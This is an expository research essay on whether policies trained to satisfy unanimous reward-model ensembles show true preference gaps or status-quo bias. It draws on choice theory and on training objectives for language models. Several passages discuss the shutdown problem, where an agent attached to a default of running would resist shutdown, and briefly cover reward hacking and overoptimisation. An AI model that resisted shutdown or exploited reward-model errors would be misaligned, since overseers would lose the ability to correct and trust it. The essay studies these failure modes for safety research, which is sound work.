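# Preference gaps or status-quo bias: how to test a policy trained to satisfy a unanimous ensemble

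## Preference gaps, indifference and unanimous ensembles

A policy is the rule, learned in training, that gives an AI agent's probability of each action in each situation. Developers often shape a policy with a reward model, a second program that scores the agent's behaviour. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the common method for language models. The model writes pairs of answers, and a person picks the better one in each pair. The developers fit a reward model to those picks to predict which answers people will favour, then train the language model further using its predictions. An ensemble is a set of reward models, called members, that each score the same behaviour separately. Members can differ because they learned from different people, data or random starting points.

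A cautious developer might want the policy to change its behaviour only when no member of the ensemble scores the new behaviour lower than the old and at least one scores it higher. A policy that learns this rule will turn down many swaps. It may do so because it has no preference between the options, or because it favours the behaviour it started with, which in people is called status-quo bias. No published experiment has run a full set of tests to distinguish these explanations in a policy trained this way. The evidence comes from choice theory, experiments on people, and agents trained by other means to be neutral about when they are shut down.

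### Two ways to have no preference

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Most of decision theory assumes completeness, and the training recipe above does too, since the person comparing two answers has to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing a choice can make a person look irrational in the training data, because she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow if she cannot compare them.

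A customer choosing between a week by the sea and a week in Rome, at the same price, says she has no preference. The travel agent then adds free breakfast to the Rome trip. If she now chooses Rome, and would have chosen the sea had it come with the breakfast instead, she was indifferent. She valued the trips equally, so any small extra was enough to decide between them. But she may well still have no preference between the trips, although she would certainly choose Rome with breakfast over Rome without it. In that case she has a preference gap.

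So any small improvement to one option creates a preference under indifference, but not under a preference gap. A large enough improvement may still create a preference where there is a gap, as a free month in Rome might here.

Economists use much the same test. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) build on earlier work by Kfir Eliaz and Ok. They count a person as indifferent between two options only if both compare in the same way with every third option. A person who is merely unable to compare x with y may prefer x plus a few cents to x, but not to y.

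### Ranking by unanimity

Write $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the scores that the $n$ ensemble members give. Unanimity ranks option X above option Y when

- $u_i(X) \ge u_i(Y)$ for every member $i$, and
- $u_j(X) > u_j(Y)$ for at least one member $j$.

With a single member, this ranking is complete because any two scores are either equal or in order. It stops being complete once two members disagree. Suppose member 1 scores X higher and member 2 scores Y higher. Neither option can then rank above the other, because each has a lower score from one member.

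We can show that the result is a gap and not indifference by using a sweetening, which is a small change to one option that every ensemble member counts as an improvement. Let $m = u_2(Y) - u_2(X)$ be the margin by which member 2 favours Y. If we sweeten X but raise member 2's score for it by less than $m$, member 2 still scores Y higher, so the improved X does not rank above Y. Indifference requires every member to give X and Y exactly the same score, and then any sweetening breaks the tie. Reward models output fine-grained numbers, so exact ties across a whole ensemble should be rare.

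Ok and Tserenjigmid give a small example that works well here. Let two members score three options as follows, with B+ as a sweetened version of B:

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| B+ | 6 | 1 |

Unanimity ranks B+ above B but leaves a preference gap between A and each of them. Member 2 favours A over B by 5 points, so a sweetening of B has to add at least 5 points to member 2's score to close the gap. If the scores are averaged instead, A and B both get 2.5 and B+ gets 3.5, so an agent that follows the average is indifferent between A and B and prefers B+ to A.

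A developer who asks for unanimity may accept the gaps to avoid the defects of averaging and majority voting. Averaging removes the gaps, but it lets a large gain on one member's scale outweigh another member's objection, which they want to avoid. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, point out that a board of directors or a family can rank its options by unanimity, which gives an incomplete ranking, or by majority, which can give a cyclic one. If three members order three options as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

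Members may disagree because they lack data, or in ways that nothing would resolve. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an incomplete ranking "assertive" if it would stay incomplete after all possible reasoning, and "tentative" if the gap comes from missing information or unfinished thought. Sen's example of an assertive gap is a man who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people, but not both, and who concludes that neither choice is at least as good as the other. Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starved between two haystacks, had a tentative gap, since one of the stacks was very likely bigger. Reward models that learned from people with different values may disagree in the assertive way. Those that differ only in their random starting points probably disagree because they had too little data, but the unanimity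 ranking looks the same in both cases.

### Two rules for acting on the ranking

A ranking with gaps does not yet say what to do. The veto rule fills the space with a default, the option that results if the agent does nothing or keeps its initial behaviour. It reads: leave the default only for an option that unanimity ranks above it. Economists have known the idea since the 1980s. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped completeness from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty and put an "inertia assumption" in its place, under which a person accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. (Bewley's unanimity runs over a set of probability estimates, where an ensemble's runs over reward models.)

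Maximality lets an agent choose any option as long as it doesn't prefer another available one. It uses no default. Sen contrasts this with optimality, which requires an option at least as good as all the others. If two options are unranked against each other and the agent prefers both to everything else, both are maximal but neither is optimal, and a reasonable person can take either. For the donkey, that means walking to either haystack. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Richard Bradley between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and the one it actually makes. Maximality only determines which choices are permitted, so something else, perhaps a coin flip or a habit, has to determine which one the agent makes.

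Put the agent in front of A, B and B+ and vary the default:

| Default | Veto rule | Maximality |
|---|---|---|
| A | keep A | A or B+ |
| B | move to B+ | A or B+ |
| B+ | keep B+ | A or B+ |

The veto column assumes that the agent takes an improvement when one is available, although a policy that never moved would also obey the veto rule. Maximality permits every choice in that column, so one observed choice cannot show which rule the agent follows. An agent that follows maximality but habitually stays put could match the entire column.

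### The pizza agent

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers pizza with pepperoni, mushroom or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has. This isn't self-defeating, because a trader who drains money from agents with circular preferences does so by charging a little for each swap, and this agent refuses to swap one topping for the other.

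Wentworth stresses that the agent is also not indifferent, because an indifferent agent would trade back and forth as long as the trades were free. He suggests thinking of it as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They score plain cheese (0, 0), pepperoni alone (1, 0), mushrooms alone (0, 1), and the pizza with both (1, 1). The committee will go from cheese to either topping and from either topping to both, but never from one topping to the other. (Wentworth's committee also allows changes that leave every score the same, which the veto rule as worded above does not.) For any finite set of options and any preferences without cycles, some committee of this kind reproduces those preferences.

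But Wentworth describes the committee's missing preference as "a real preference to stay in the current state," which is close to a definition of status-quo bias. The unanimity ranking contains no preference for staying, only a gap between pepperoni and mushroom, and the agent stays because of the veto rule. An observer would see the agent turn down both swaps in either case. Nishimura and Ok's model of choice includes this difficulty. It pairs a ranking the agent is sure of with the choices it makes when it has to choose, and only the choices are observable.

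Wentworth has since changed his mind about whether such an agent is as harmless as it looks. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine two diners who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. No single utility function fits the pair's preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would equal both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, which both diners deny. Their vetoes can leave them both worse off. John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so if they only ever receive those two offers, they stay stuck on mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the diners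 should sign a contract to drop these vetoes with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni in place of some of the mushroom. The contract fills in the missing preferences. Petersen disputes that the gaps must be filled, and proves that an agent can keep them and still avoid such losses if it looks ahead and refuses any plan that is worse than another it could have followed.

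Reward models do not make contracts with each other to remove preference gaps, but Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer or the training process could remove the gaps by optimising the preferences in advance. Training a policy to satisfy a unanimous ensemble therefore does not guarantee that the finished policy still has them.

### Why shutdown comes into it

Much of the interest in preference gaps comes from the shutdown problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Under six assumptions about preferences and planning, Thornley proved that an agent will reliably act to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and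 to cause it if it has the opposite preference. An agent with complete preferences can hardly avoid having one of these two preferences. Suppose a money-making agent is indifferent between earning ten pounds in a one-day run and twelve in a two-day run. It would prefer the longer run if the twelve pounds became thirteen, and the shorter run if they became eleven. It has no reason to interfere only when the options are exactly balanced, which will rarely happen if it cares about every pound. Thornley proposes giving the agent a preference gap between any two courses of events that differ in trajectory-length, which is how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent can still prefer more money to less over runs of the same length, but no sum of money makes it prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

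Benavoli and colleagues propose instead giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other goal. Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem shows as much about catastrophic risk as people have thought, and argues that the technical remedies considerably reduce performance. An agent is neutral if it never gives anything up to make earlier or later shutdown more likely, and a preference gap ensures this only under further conditions.

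A unanimous ensemble looks like a natural source of preference gaps, since members that disagree about whether a longer run is better leave the two lengths unranked. But when a policy trained on such an ensemble refuses to trade one option for another, it may lack a preference between them, or it may only have learned to stay with its default. Which of these is true could decide how it treats its shutdown button. If its default is to keep running, an attachment to that default is a reason to resist shutdown. Even an agent that leaves the button alone may be doing so because that is its default, rather than because it is neutral about when it stops.

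## How unanimity training ties a policy to its starting point

To train a policy on a unanimous ensemble, a developer first has to turn unanimity into something a training program can optimise, and there are at least four ways to do this. Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $J_i(\pi)$ is the average score that member $i$ gives to the behaviour of $\pi$.

| Rule | What the training does |
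|---|---|
| Lowest score | maximise $\min_i J_i(\pi)$ |
| Lowest gain | maximise $\min_i \,[J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_0)]$ |
| Floor | maximise $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(\pi)$, while keeping $J_i(\pi) \ge J_i(\pi_0)$ for every $i$ |
| Common direction | start at $\pi_0$ and take small steps that raise every $J_i$, until no such step exists |

The initial policy does not appear in the lowest-score rule. It appears in the other three, and there it acts as the default.

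### The lowest score leaves no gaps

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained language models using the lowest score that any ensemble member gave each answer. They called this worst-case optimisation.

Taking the lowest score across members gives each option a single number, so the ranking is complete, just as it is with one member, even though an answer does well only if every member scores it well. In the earlier example, options A, B and B+ have scores (0, 5), (5, 0) and (6, 1), so their lowest scores are 0, 0 and 1. An agent that follows the lowest score is therefore indifferent between A and B and prefers B+ to A, whereas unanimity leaves a preference gap between A and each of the other two.

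Ranking outcomes by their lowest score can also overrule a member. A move from (1, 10) to (2, 2) counts as an improvement because it raises the lowest score from 1 to 2, although member 2 loses eight points. This rule also ranks (1, 5) and (1, 9) equally, although the second ranks higher under unanimity.

Coste and colleagues also tried uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which takes the members' average score and subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of their variance. This objective is complete for the same reason, and it can reject a change that unanimity approves. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an option with scores (5, 5) gets 5, while one with scores (5, 11) gets 3.5, because its average is 8 and its variance is 9.

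Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect these methods through one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The expectation is over the members' scores $r$ for an answer. The formula approaches the average score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals their average minus their variance divided by $2\beta$. No value of $\beta$ produces a gap, because each answer always gets a single number.

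The ranking of policies does depend on whether the minimum applies to each answer, as in these papers, or to the policy's average scores, as in the table above. A policy that picks A and B equally often gets an average of 2.5 from both members, while one that always picks A gets 0 from member 1. The table's version therefore ranks the even mix above either option alone, while the per-answer version ranks all three equally. Both versions still rank every pair of policies.

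### Gains over the initial policy

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, studied the lowest gain for organisations, such as a company or a hospital, that have data from their current strategy and want a new one that is sure to be no worse. Their ensemble is a set of possible models of how the world responds to actions, rather than a set of reward models. They look for the policy

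$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\xi} \left(\rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_B,\xi)\right)$$

where $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ if model $\xi$ is the true one, and $\pi_B$ is the baseline, meaning the current strategy. The baseline's own gain is 0 under every model. The chosen policy therefore has a lowest gain of at least 0.

With reward models as members, the three options come out like this:

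| Default | Lowest gain of A | Lowest gain of B | Lowest gain of B+ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −5 | −4 | keep A |
| B | −5 | 0 | 1 | move to B+ |
| B+ | −6 | −1 | 0 | keep B+ |

The choices match those of the veto rule, but each row is a complete ranking, and the rows contradict each other. The rule ranks A above B+ if training starts from A, and B+ above A if it starts from B. The members have a preference gap between A and B+, and training has replaced it with a preference that depends on the default.

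Disagreement doesn't always keep a policy at its starting point, because the policy can randomize between actions. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, one action gains 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees an average gain of 1/2 under both models. Randomizing can also combine changes that the rule would reject separately. If one change brings two members gains of 3 and −1, and another brings them −1 and 3, an even mix gives each member an average gain of 1. Wentworth and Lorell's contract between the two pizza diners works in much the same way.

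The lowest-gain and lowest-score rules coincide if every member gives the initial policy the same score, because subtracting the same constant from every member's scores doesn't change how policies rank. Petrik and colleagues use this to make their problem tractable, by assuming that the baseline's consequences are known exactly. A developer who shifts each member's scores so that the initial policy gets zero has switched from the lowest score to the lowest gain, perhaps without meaning to.

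Economists face the same choice when data cannot settle whether a programme works. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares maximising the worst-case outcome with maximising the worst-case gain over a baseline. Suppose the data show only that job training changes a worker's earnings by between −£500 and +£2,000. If the baseline is no training, the worst-case gain from training her is −£500, so she stays untrained. If the baseline is to train everyone, the same data give a worst-case gain of −£2,000 from leaving her out, so she gets the training.

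Researchers have also applied the lowest-gain objective to language models. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) gives an algorithm that maximises a policy's lowest gain over a reference policy across all the reward functions within a margin of error of the one that best fits people's comparisons.

### A floor under every member

The floor rule maximises the members' average but rules out any policy that leaves a member worse off than at the start. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) developed a version with several reward signals and user-chosen weights. They maximise the weighted sum of the returns while requiring that, with high probability, no return falls more than a small margin below the baseline's. The problem always has a solution because the baseline itself meets this requirement. They added the floor because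 users may choose the weights badly. They tested the method on a simulated grid world and on hospital data about fluids and drugs for sepsis.

*SNPL* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each protected outcome. Its algorithm returns a new policy only if it can establish, with high probability, that no protected outcome falls further than its tolerance allows. When every tolerance is zero, this condition is close to the veto rule.

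If training starts from A, both B and B+ fall below member 2's floor of 5, so the policy keeps A. If it starts from B, only B+ is both allowed and better. The lowest-gain rule makes the same choices, but the two rules can differ when several improvements are available. Suppose the initial policy scores (0, 0) and the alternatives score (1, 1) and (0, 10). Unanimity ranks both alternatives above the start but leaves a gap between them. The lowest-gain rule picks (1, 1), since its lowest gain is 1 instead of 0. The floor rule picks (0, 10), since its average is 5 instead of 1.

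The floor's ranking is therefore complete among the policies that clear it. It doesn't cover the others, because the policy is not allowed to choose them.

### Steps that raise every score

The common-direction rule works with gradients. A member's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that member's score fastest. Training looks for a direction $d$ with

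$$\nabla J_i(\pi) \cdot d > 0 \quad \text{for every member } i$$

and stops when there is none. Such a stopping point is called Pareto-critical.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply a related rule to language models. They point out that training on a weighted sum of objectives can miss directions that improve all of them. Their method adjusts the update when the objectives' gradients conflict, and they prove that it converges to Pareto-critical points that respect the user's weights. It gave better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks. The method learns directly from people's comparisons, using the separate objectives in place of reward models.

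One obstacle to using gradients this way is the amount of computation required. According to He and Maghsudi's *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), the computation in traditional methods grows with the number of parameters, often billions, multiplied by the square of the number of objectives. They replaced the search for a direction with a simpler problem that has an exact solution, and tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

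Some methods use a softer version of the rule. *CoCoA* (2026), on adapting models to different cultures, trains on two objectives whose gradients sometimes conflict. When they do, it removes part of each gradient that opposes the other, and removes less from the gradient of the objective that is further from its target. Training can then continue at points where the strict rule would stop it.

Suppose two members disagree, and a policy chooses B with probability $p$ and A otherwise. Member 1's average score is $5p$ and member 2's is $5(1-p)$. Any change in $p$ raises one score and lowers the other, so under the strict rule training stops before its first step. The policy stays where it started, whether at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.5$. The lowest-gain and floor rules also leave $p$ unchanged. Maximising the lowest average score instead moves $p$ to 0.5 from any start, which is why retraining from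 another start is a useful test.

If B+ is also available, both members gain whenever probability moves from B to B+. The policy eventually stops choosing B, but how it divides its choices between A and B+ depends on where it started and which steps it took.

This rule stays the closest of the four to the incomplete unanimity ranking because it never weighs one member's gain against another's loss. But it compares the current policy only with its near neighbours. Training may therefore fail to reach a distant policy that every member scores higher, if the small steps towards it lower some member's score first. The trained policy would then keep its default even though unanimity ranks another option above it.

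### The penalty for leaving the initial policy

A policy can also stick to its starting point when there is only one reward model and nothing to disagree about. Standard training from human feedback maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the initial one. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. The objective is

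$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hahami and colleagues give the well-known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

For two options X and Y, this means that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in reward:

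$$\frac{\pi^*(Y)}{\pi^*(X)} = \frac{\pi_0(Y)}{\pi_0(X)}\, e^{(r(Y)-r(X))/\beta}$$

Suppose the initial policy favours X over Y by 99 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05. To reach even odds, the exponential has to equal 99, so Y needs a reward advantage of $0.05 \times \ln 99$, or about 0.23.

| Reward advantage of Y | Probability of choosing Y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 7% |
| 0.23 | 50% |
| 0.46 | 99% |

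Even when the reward model gives Y an advantage of 0.10, the policy picks X 93% of the time. Someone who saw only a few choices might conclude that the policy never switches, but even a tiny improvement to Y slightly raises the odds that the policy picks it. This cannot be a preference gap, because there is only one reward model.

The penalty also makes the result of the lowest-score rule depend on the starting point. A and B have the same lowest score, so they get the same exponential factor, and the policy keeps its exact initial odds between them. If it chose A over B 99% of the time before training, it will still do so afterward, even though the score it was trained on favors neither.

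*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to train a policy without the regularisation penalty, by fine-tuning the reward model to give cautious scores and then optimising the policy against it.

### Too little exploration, training or data

The formula above describes the end of a perfect training run. In a real run, the policy can earn rewards only for answers it produces. Suppose the initial policy gives a certain answer once in a million tries, and the run samples 100,000 answers. If those odds stay the same during training, the answer has only about a one in ten chance of appearing at all. The policy may therefore continue to give that answer very rarely, even if every member of the ensemble would score it highest.

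Current methods do little to prevent this. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) observe that several popular methods for training language models on fresh answers lack a mechanism for seeking out answers of uncertain quality. They suggest that an ensemble could provide one by making the policy optimistic about answers the members disagree on.

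A run can also stop too early. Coste and colleagues normally trained for 3,000 steps, but they needed 6,000 with their largest reward models because the policy changed more slowly. Stopping those runs at 3,000 would have left the policy closer to its starting point for reasons unrelated to its preferences.

Some methods deliberately copy the baseline where data are scarce. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discuss one such algorithm, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each situation in the data. When a count falls below a set threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It then puts the remaining probability on the action that looks best among those with enough data.

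*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learner abstain in uncertain cases and uses the baseline's decision there. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method kept its rate of false improvements at or below 5%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing how many answers a language model should draft before a reward model picks one. It uses a single draft unless a statistical lower bound on the improvement from drafting more is above zero.

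As the sample grows, the caution in that last method disappears, and the method ends up choosing the best number of drafts among those it considers. Sen's tentative gaps should also disappear as the sample grows, because they come from missing information, but assertive gaps should not.

### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy's score on a learned reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and had it label pairs of answers. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, each with a different random seed, and used them to improve a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

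In one set of tests, the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked one. The ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The lowest-score and uncertainty-weighted methods showed no overoptimisation, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy.

In the other tests, which trained the policy by reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance. In the 99-to-1 example above, Y needs a reward advantage of about 0.05 to reach even odds at a weight of 0.01, and about 0.92 at a weight of 0.2. The cautious ensemble therefore allowed a much weaker tie to the initial policy. These experiments measured the quality of answers,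 so we can't infer from them whether the policies had preference gaps.

Later work reduced the memory and time such ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave one reward model three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. This worked about as well as three separate reward models.

Barla and colleagues split the human comparisons into separate parts and train one policy on each, without reward models. They combine the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to an answer. The program draws an answer from one policy and is more likely to accept it if the others also give it a high probability. Suppose one policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, and another does the reverse. The lowest probability is 10% for each answer, so, ignoring a correction for each prompt, the program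 takes five draws on average to accept one.

The combined policy beat the initial model in 76% of comparisons with Llama and 87% with Mistral, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two rival methods. Barla and colleagues suggest that a program could output "I do not know" after too many failed draws. Disagreement would then show up as a refusal to choose, whereas the other methods pick one option despite it.

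Staying close to the initial policy during one stage of training does not guarantee safety in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training amplifies reward hacking when a reasoning model then continues learning from new answers. Reward hacking here means exploiting the reward model's errors on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

The members of an ensemble also tend to make the same mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that members often come from the same base model, and shows that if they share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to that bias. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect such an error from the members' scores alone. If every member overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if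 the answer were that much better.

Afrin and Shihab also give a formula for how much members disagree. If $J$ members have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, and no member is consistently harsher than another, their expected disagreement is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

With a correlation of 0.6, members disagree only 40% as much as they would with independent errors. An ensemble whose members share a base model and training data may therefore have fewer and narrower preference gaps than its size suggests. If a policy trained on it still refuses many swaps, the penalty or a lack of exploration becomes a more likely cause. A developer can check by comparing each member's scores for the two options. If every member favours the option the policy refused, disagreement cannot explain the refusal.

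## Why refusing to switch fits more than one explanation

Even if a developer has ruled out the penalty and poor exploration as causes, and the ensemble members do disagree, the policy's refusals don't show that it has a preference gap. An agent with complete preferences can refuse exactly the same offers.

### Three agents that refuse the same offers

Member 1 scores option B three points below option A, and member 2 scores it five points above. We add a bonus $s$ to both members' scores for B, where a negative $s$ is a penalty.

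An agent that follows the veto rule switches from A to B once $s$ passes 3, because member 1 then scores B higher too. It switches back to A once $s$ falls below −5, because member 2 scores A higher only below that point.

| Bonus on B | Agent holding A | Agent holding B |
|---|---|---|
| below −5 | keeps A | switches to A |
| between −5 and 3 | keeps A | keeps B |
| above 3 | switches to B | keeps B |

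Now take an agent with complete preferences that values B 1 point more than A and pays 4 points for any switch. With the bonus, B's advantage is $1 + s$. If the agent holds A, it switches when $1 + s > 4$, which means $s > 3$. If it holds B, it switches back when $-(1 + s) > 4$, which means $s < -5$. Its choices fill in the same table. (At exactly 3 or −5 the veto agent switches and this one is indifferent.)

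An agent that weighs losses more heavily than gains can also match the table. Suppose B is 11 points worse than A on speed and 13 points better on accuracy, the bonus adds $s$ to both of B's scores, and the agent counts every loss double. If it holds A, switching to B is worth $(13 + s) - 2(11 - s) = 3s - 9$, which is positive when $s > 3$. If it holds B, switching to A is worth $(11 - s) - 2(13 + s) = -15 - 3s$, which is positive when $s < -5$.

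The same construction works for any pair of options and any number of members. Let $L$ be the lowest of the members' score differences, B minus A, and $H$ the highest. The veto agent leaves A when $s > -L$ and leaves B when $s < -H$. An agent with a net advantage $v$ for B and a switching cost $c$ leaves A when $s > c - v$ and leaves B when $s < -c - v$. The two agents match if

$$v = \frac{H + L}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{H - L}{2}$$

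The switching cost is half the distance between the two most extreme members, so an observer would infer a larger switching cost when the members disagree more.

A single cost may not fit several pairs at once. In the earlier example, A, B and B+ had scores of (0, 5), (5, 0) and (6, 1). Matching the veto agent's refusals between A and B takes a cost of 5, but an agent that paid 5 points for every switch would never move from B to B+, which gains it only 1. The veto agent does make that move. To match it everywhere, the cost of moving from X to Y has to vary with the pair:

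$$c(X \to Y) = \text{average gain} - \text{lowest gain}$$

where the average and the minimum run over the members. Subtracting this cost from the average gain leaves the lowest gain, so the agent moves when even the member that gains least gains something. The formula may look contrived, but it would describe an agent that finds some comparisons harder than others and pays more to make the hard ones.

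The veto agent keeps A when offered B+, keeps B when offered A, and swaps B for B+. If its preferences were complete and the default had no effect on them, it would rank A at least as high as B+, B at least as high as A, and B+ above B, which is a contradiction. So the agent has a preference gap, or the default affects its choices, or both.

### Four hypotheses

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who introduced status-quo bias to economics in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), already saw possible explanations for it in economics, psychology and decision theory. For a policy that refuses to switch, four hypotheses cover the main possibilities:

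| Hypothesis | Preferences | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | complete | leaving it has a cost |
| Loss aversion | complete for each default | losses from leaving it count more than gains |
| Gap with inertia | incomplete | the agent keeps it unless it prefers something else |
| Gap without inertia | incomplete | none |

A policy can therefore have both a preference gap and status-quo bias. An agent with both has no preference between A and B, and keeps A because it is the default, as Wentworth's pizza agent does. A developer has to find out separately whether the policy lacks a preference and whether the default affects its behavior.

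A gap without inertia is the hardest of these explanations to reconcile with a long record of refusals. If the agent picks at random between options it cannot rank, the chance that it refuses five offers in a row is only 1 in 32. But it might habitually pick A over B, whichever it holds. An observer who always starts it with A would then see only refusals, and would have to start it with B to see it switch.

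The training penalty for leaving the initial policy acts somewhat like a switching cost. The floor and common-direction rules should produce something closer to a preference gap with inertia. A single training run may include both the penalty and a disagreeing ensemble, so a policy could have both a preference gap and a switching cost.

### Complete preferences held back by a default

Masatlioglu and Ok extended the standard theory of choice to people who already hold one of the options (their default) in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), then simplified and generalised the theory in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013). In the 2013 model, a person with no default picks the option with the highest utility, as in the standard theory. A person with a default first discards every option that doesn't appeal to her given that default, even if its utility is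 higher than the default's, and then picks the remaining option with the highest utility.

The fewer options that survive, the stronger the bias. A person who never discards any option is an ordinary utility maximiser, while one who discards everything except the default never switches, however good the alternatives are.

Masatlioglu and Ok then prove that, under slightly stronger assumptions, the same behaviour can also be described as scoring each option on several criteria and leaving the default only for an option that is at least as good on every one. If several options qualify, the person takes the one with the highest total. With ensemble members as the criteria, the condition for leaving the default is the veto rule, and the choice among qualifying options is the floor rule from the previous section.

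For a finite set of options, both descriptions hold under the same three conditions:

- Her choices are consistent with each other as long as the default stays the same.
- If she would leave x for y, she would choose y, and only y, when y is itself the default.
- A default so bad that she would leave it for anything else on offer has no influence on her choice. Someone who must choose between a job in Boston, a job in San Diego and homelessness will compare the two jobs in the same way whether or not she is already homeless.

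Any choices that fit one description therefore fit the other, including choices made without a default. This result is stronger than the two-option example because it covers whole menus. It also shows how small the difference between the hypotheses can be. Without a default, a person of this kind always reaches a ranking by adding up her scores, so one could fairly say that she has no preference gaps, only a default that keeps her from following that ranking.

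### Losses that count more than gains

In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's theory of loss aversion, the agent instead measures every option by its gains and losses relative to the default, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The agent's preferences are complete for any given default, but they change when the default changes.

If the agent treats each member's score as a separate feature, the veto rule is the limit of loss aversion. With score differences of −3 and +5, and losses weighted $\lambda$ times as heavily as gains, the agent leaves A when $s$ exceeds $(3\lambda - 5)/(1 + \lambda)$ and leaves B when $s$ falls below $(3 - 5\lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$:

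| Weight on losses | Leaves A above | Leaves B below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −2.33 |
| 9 | 2.2 | −4.2 |
| 99 | 2.92 | −4.92 |

With a weight of 1, the agent does not favor its default. As the weight grows, the thresholds approach 3 and −5, where no gain can make up for any member's loss.

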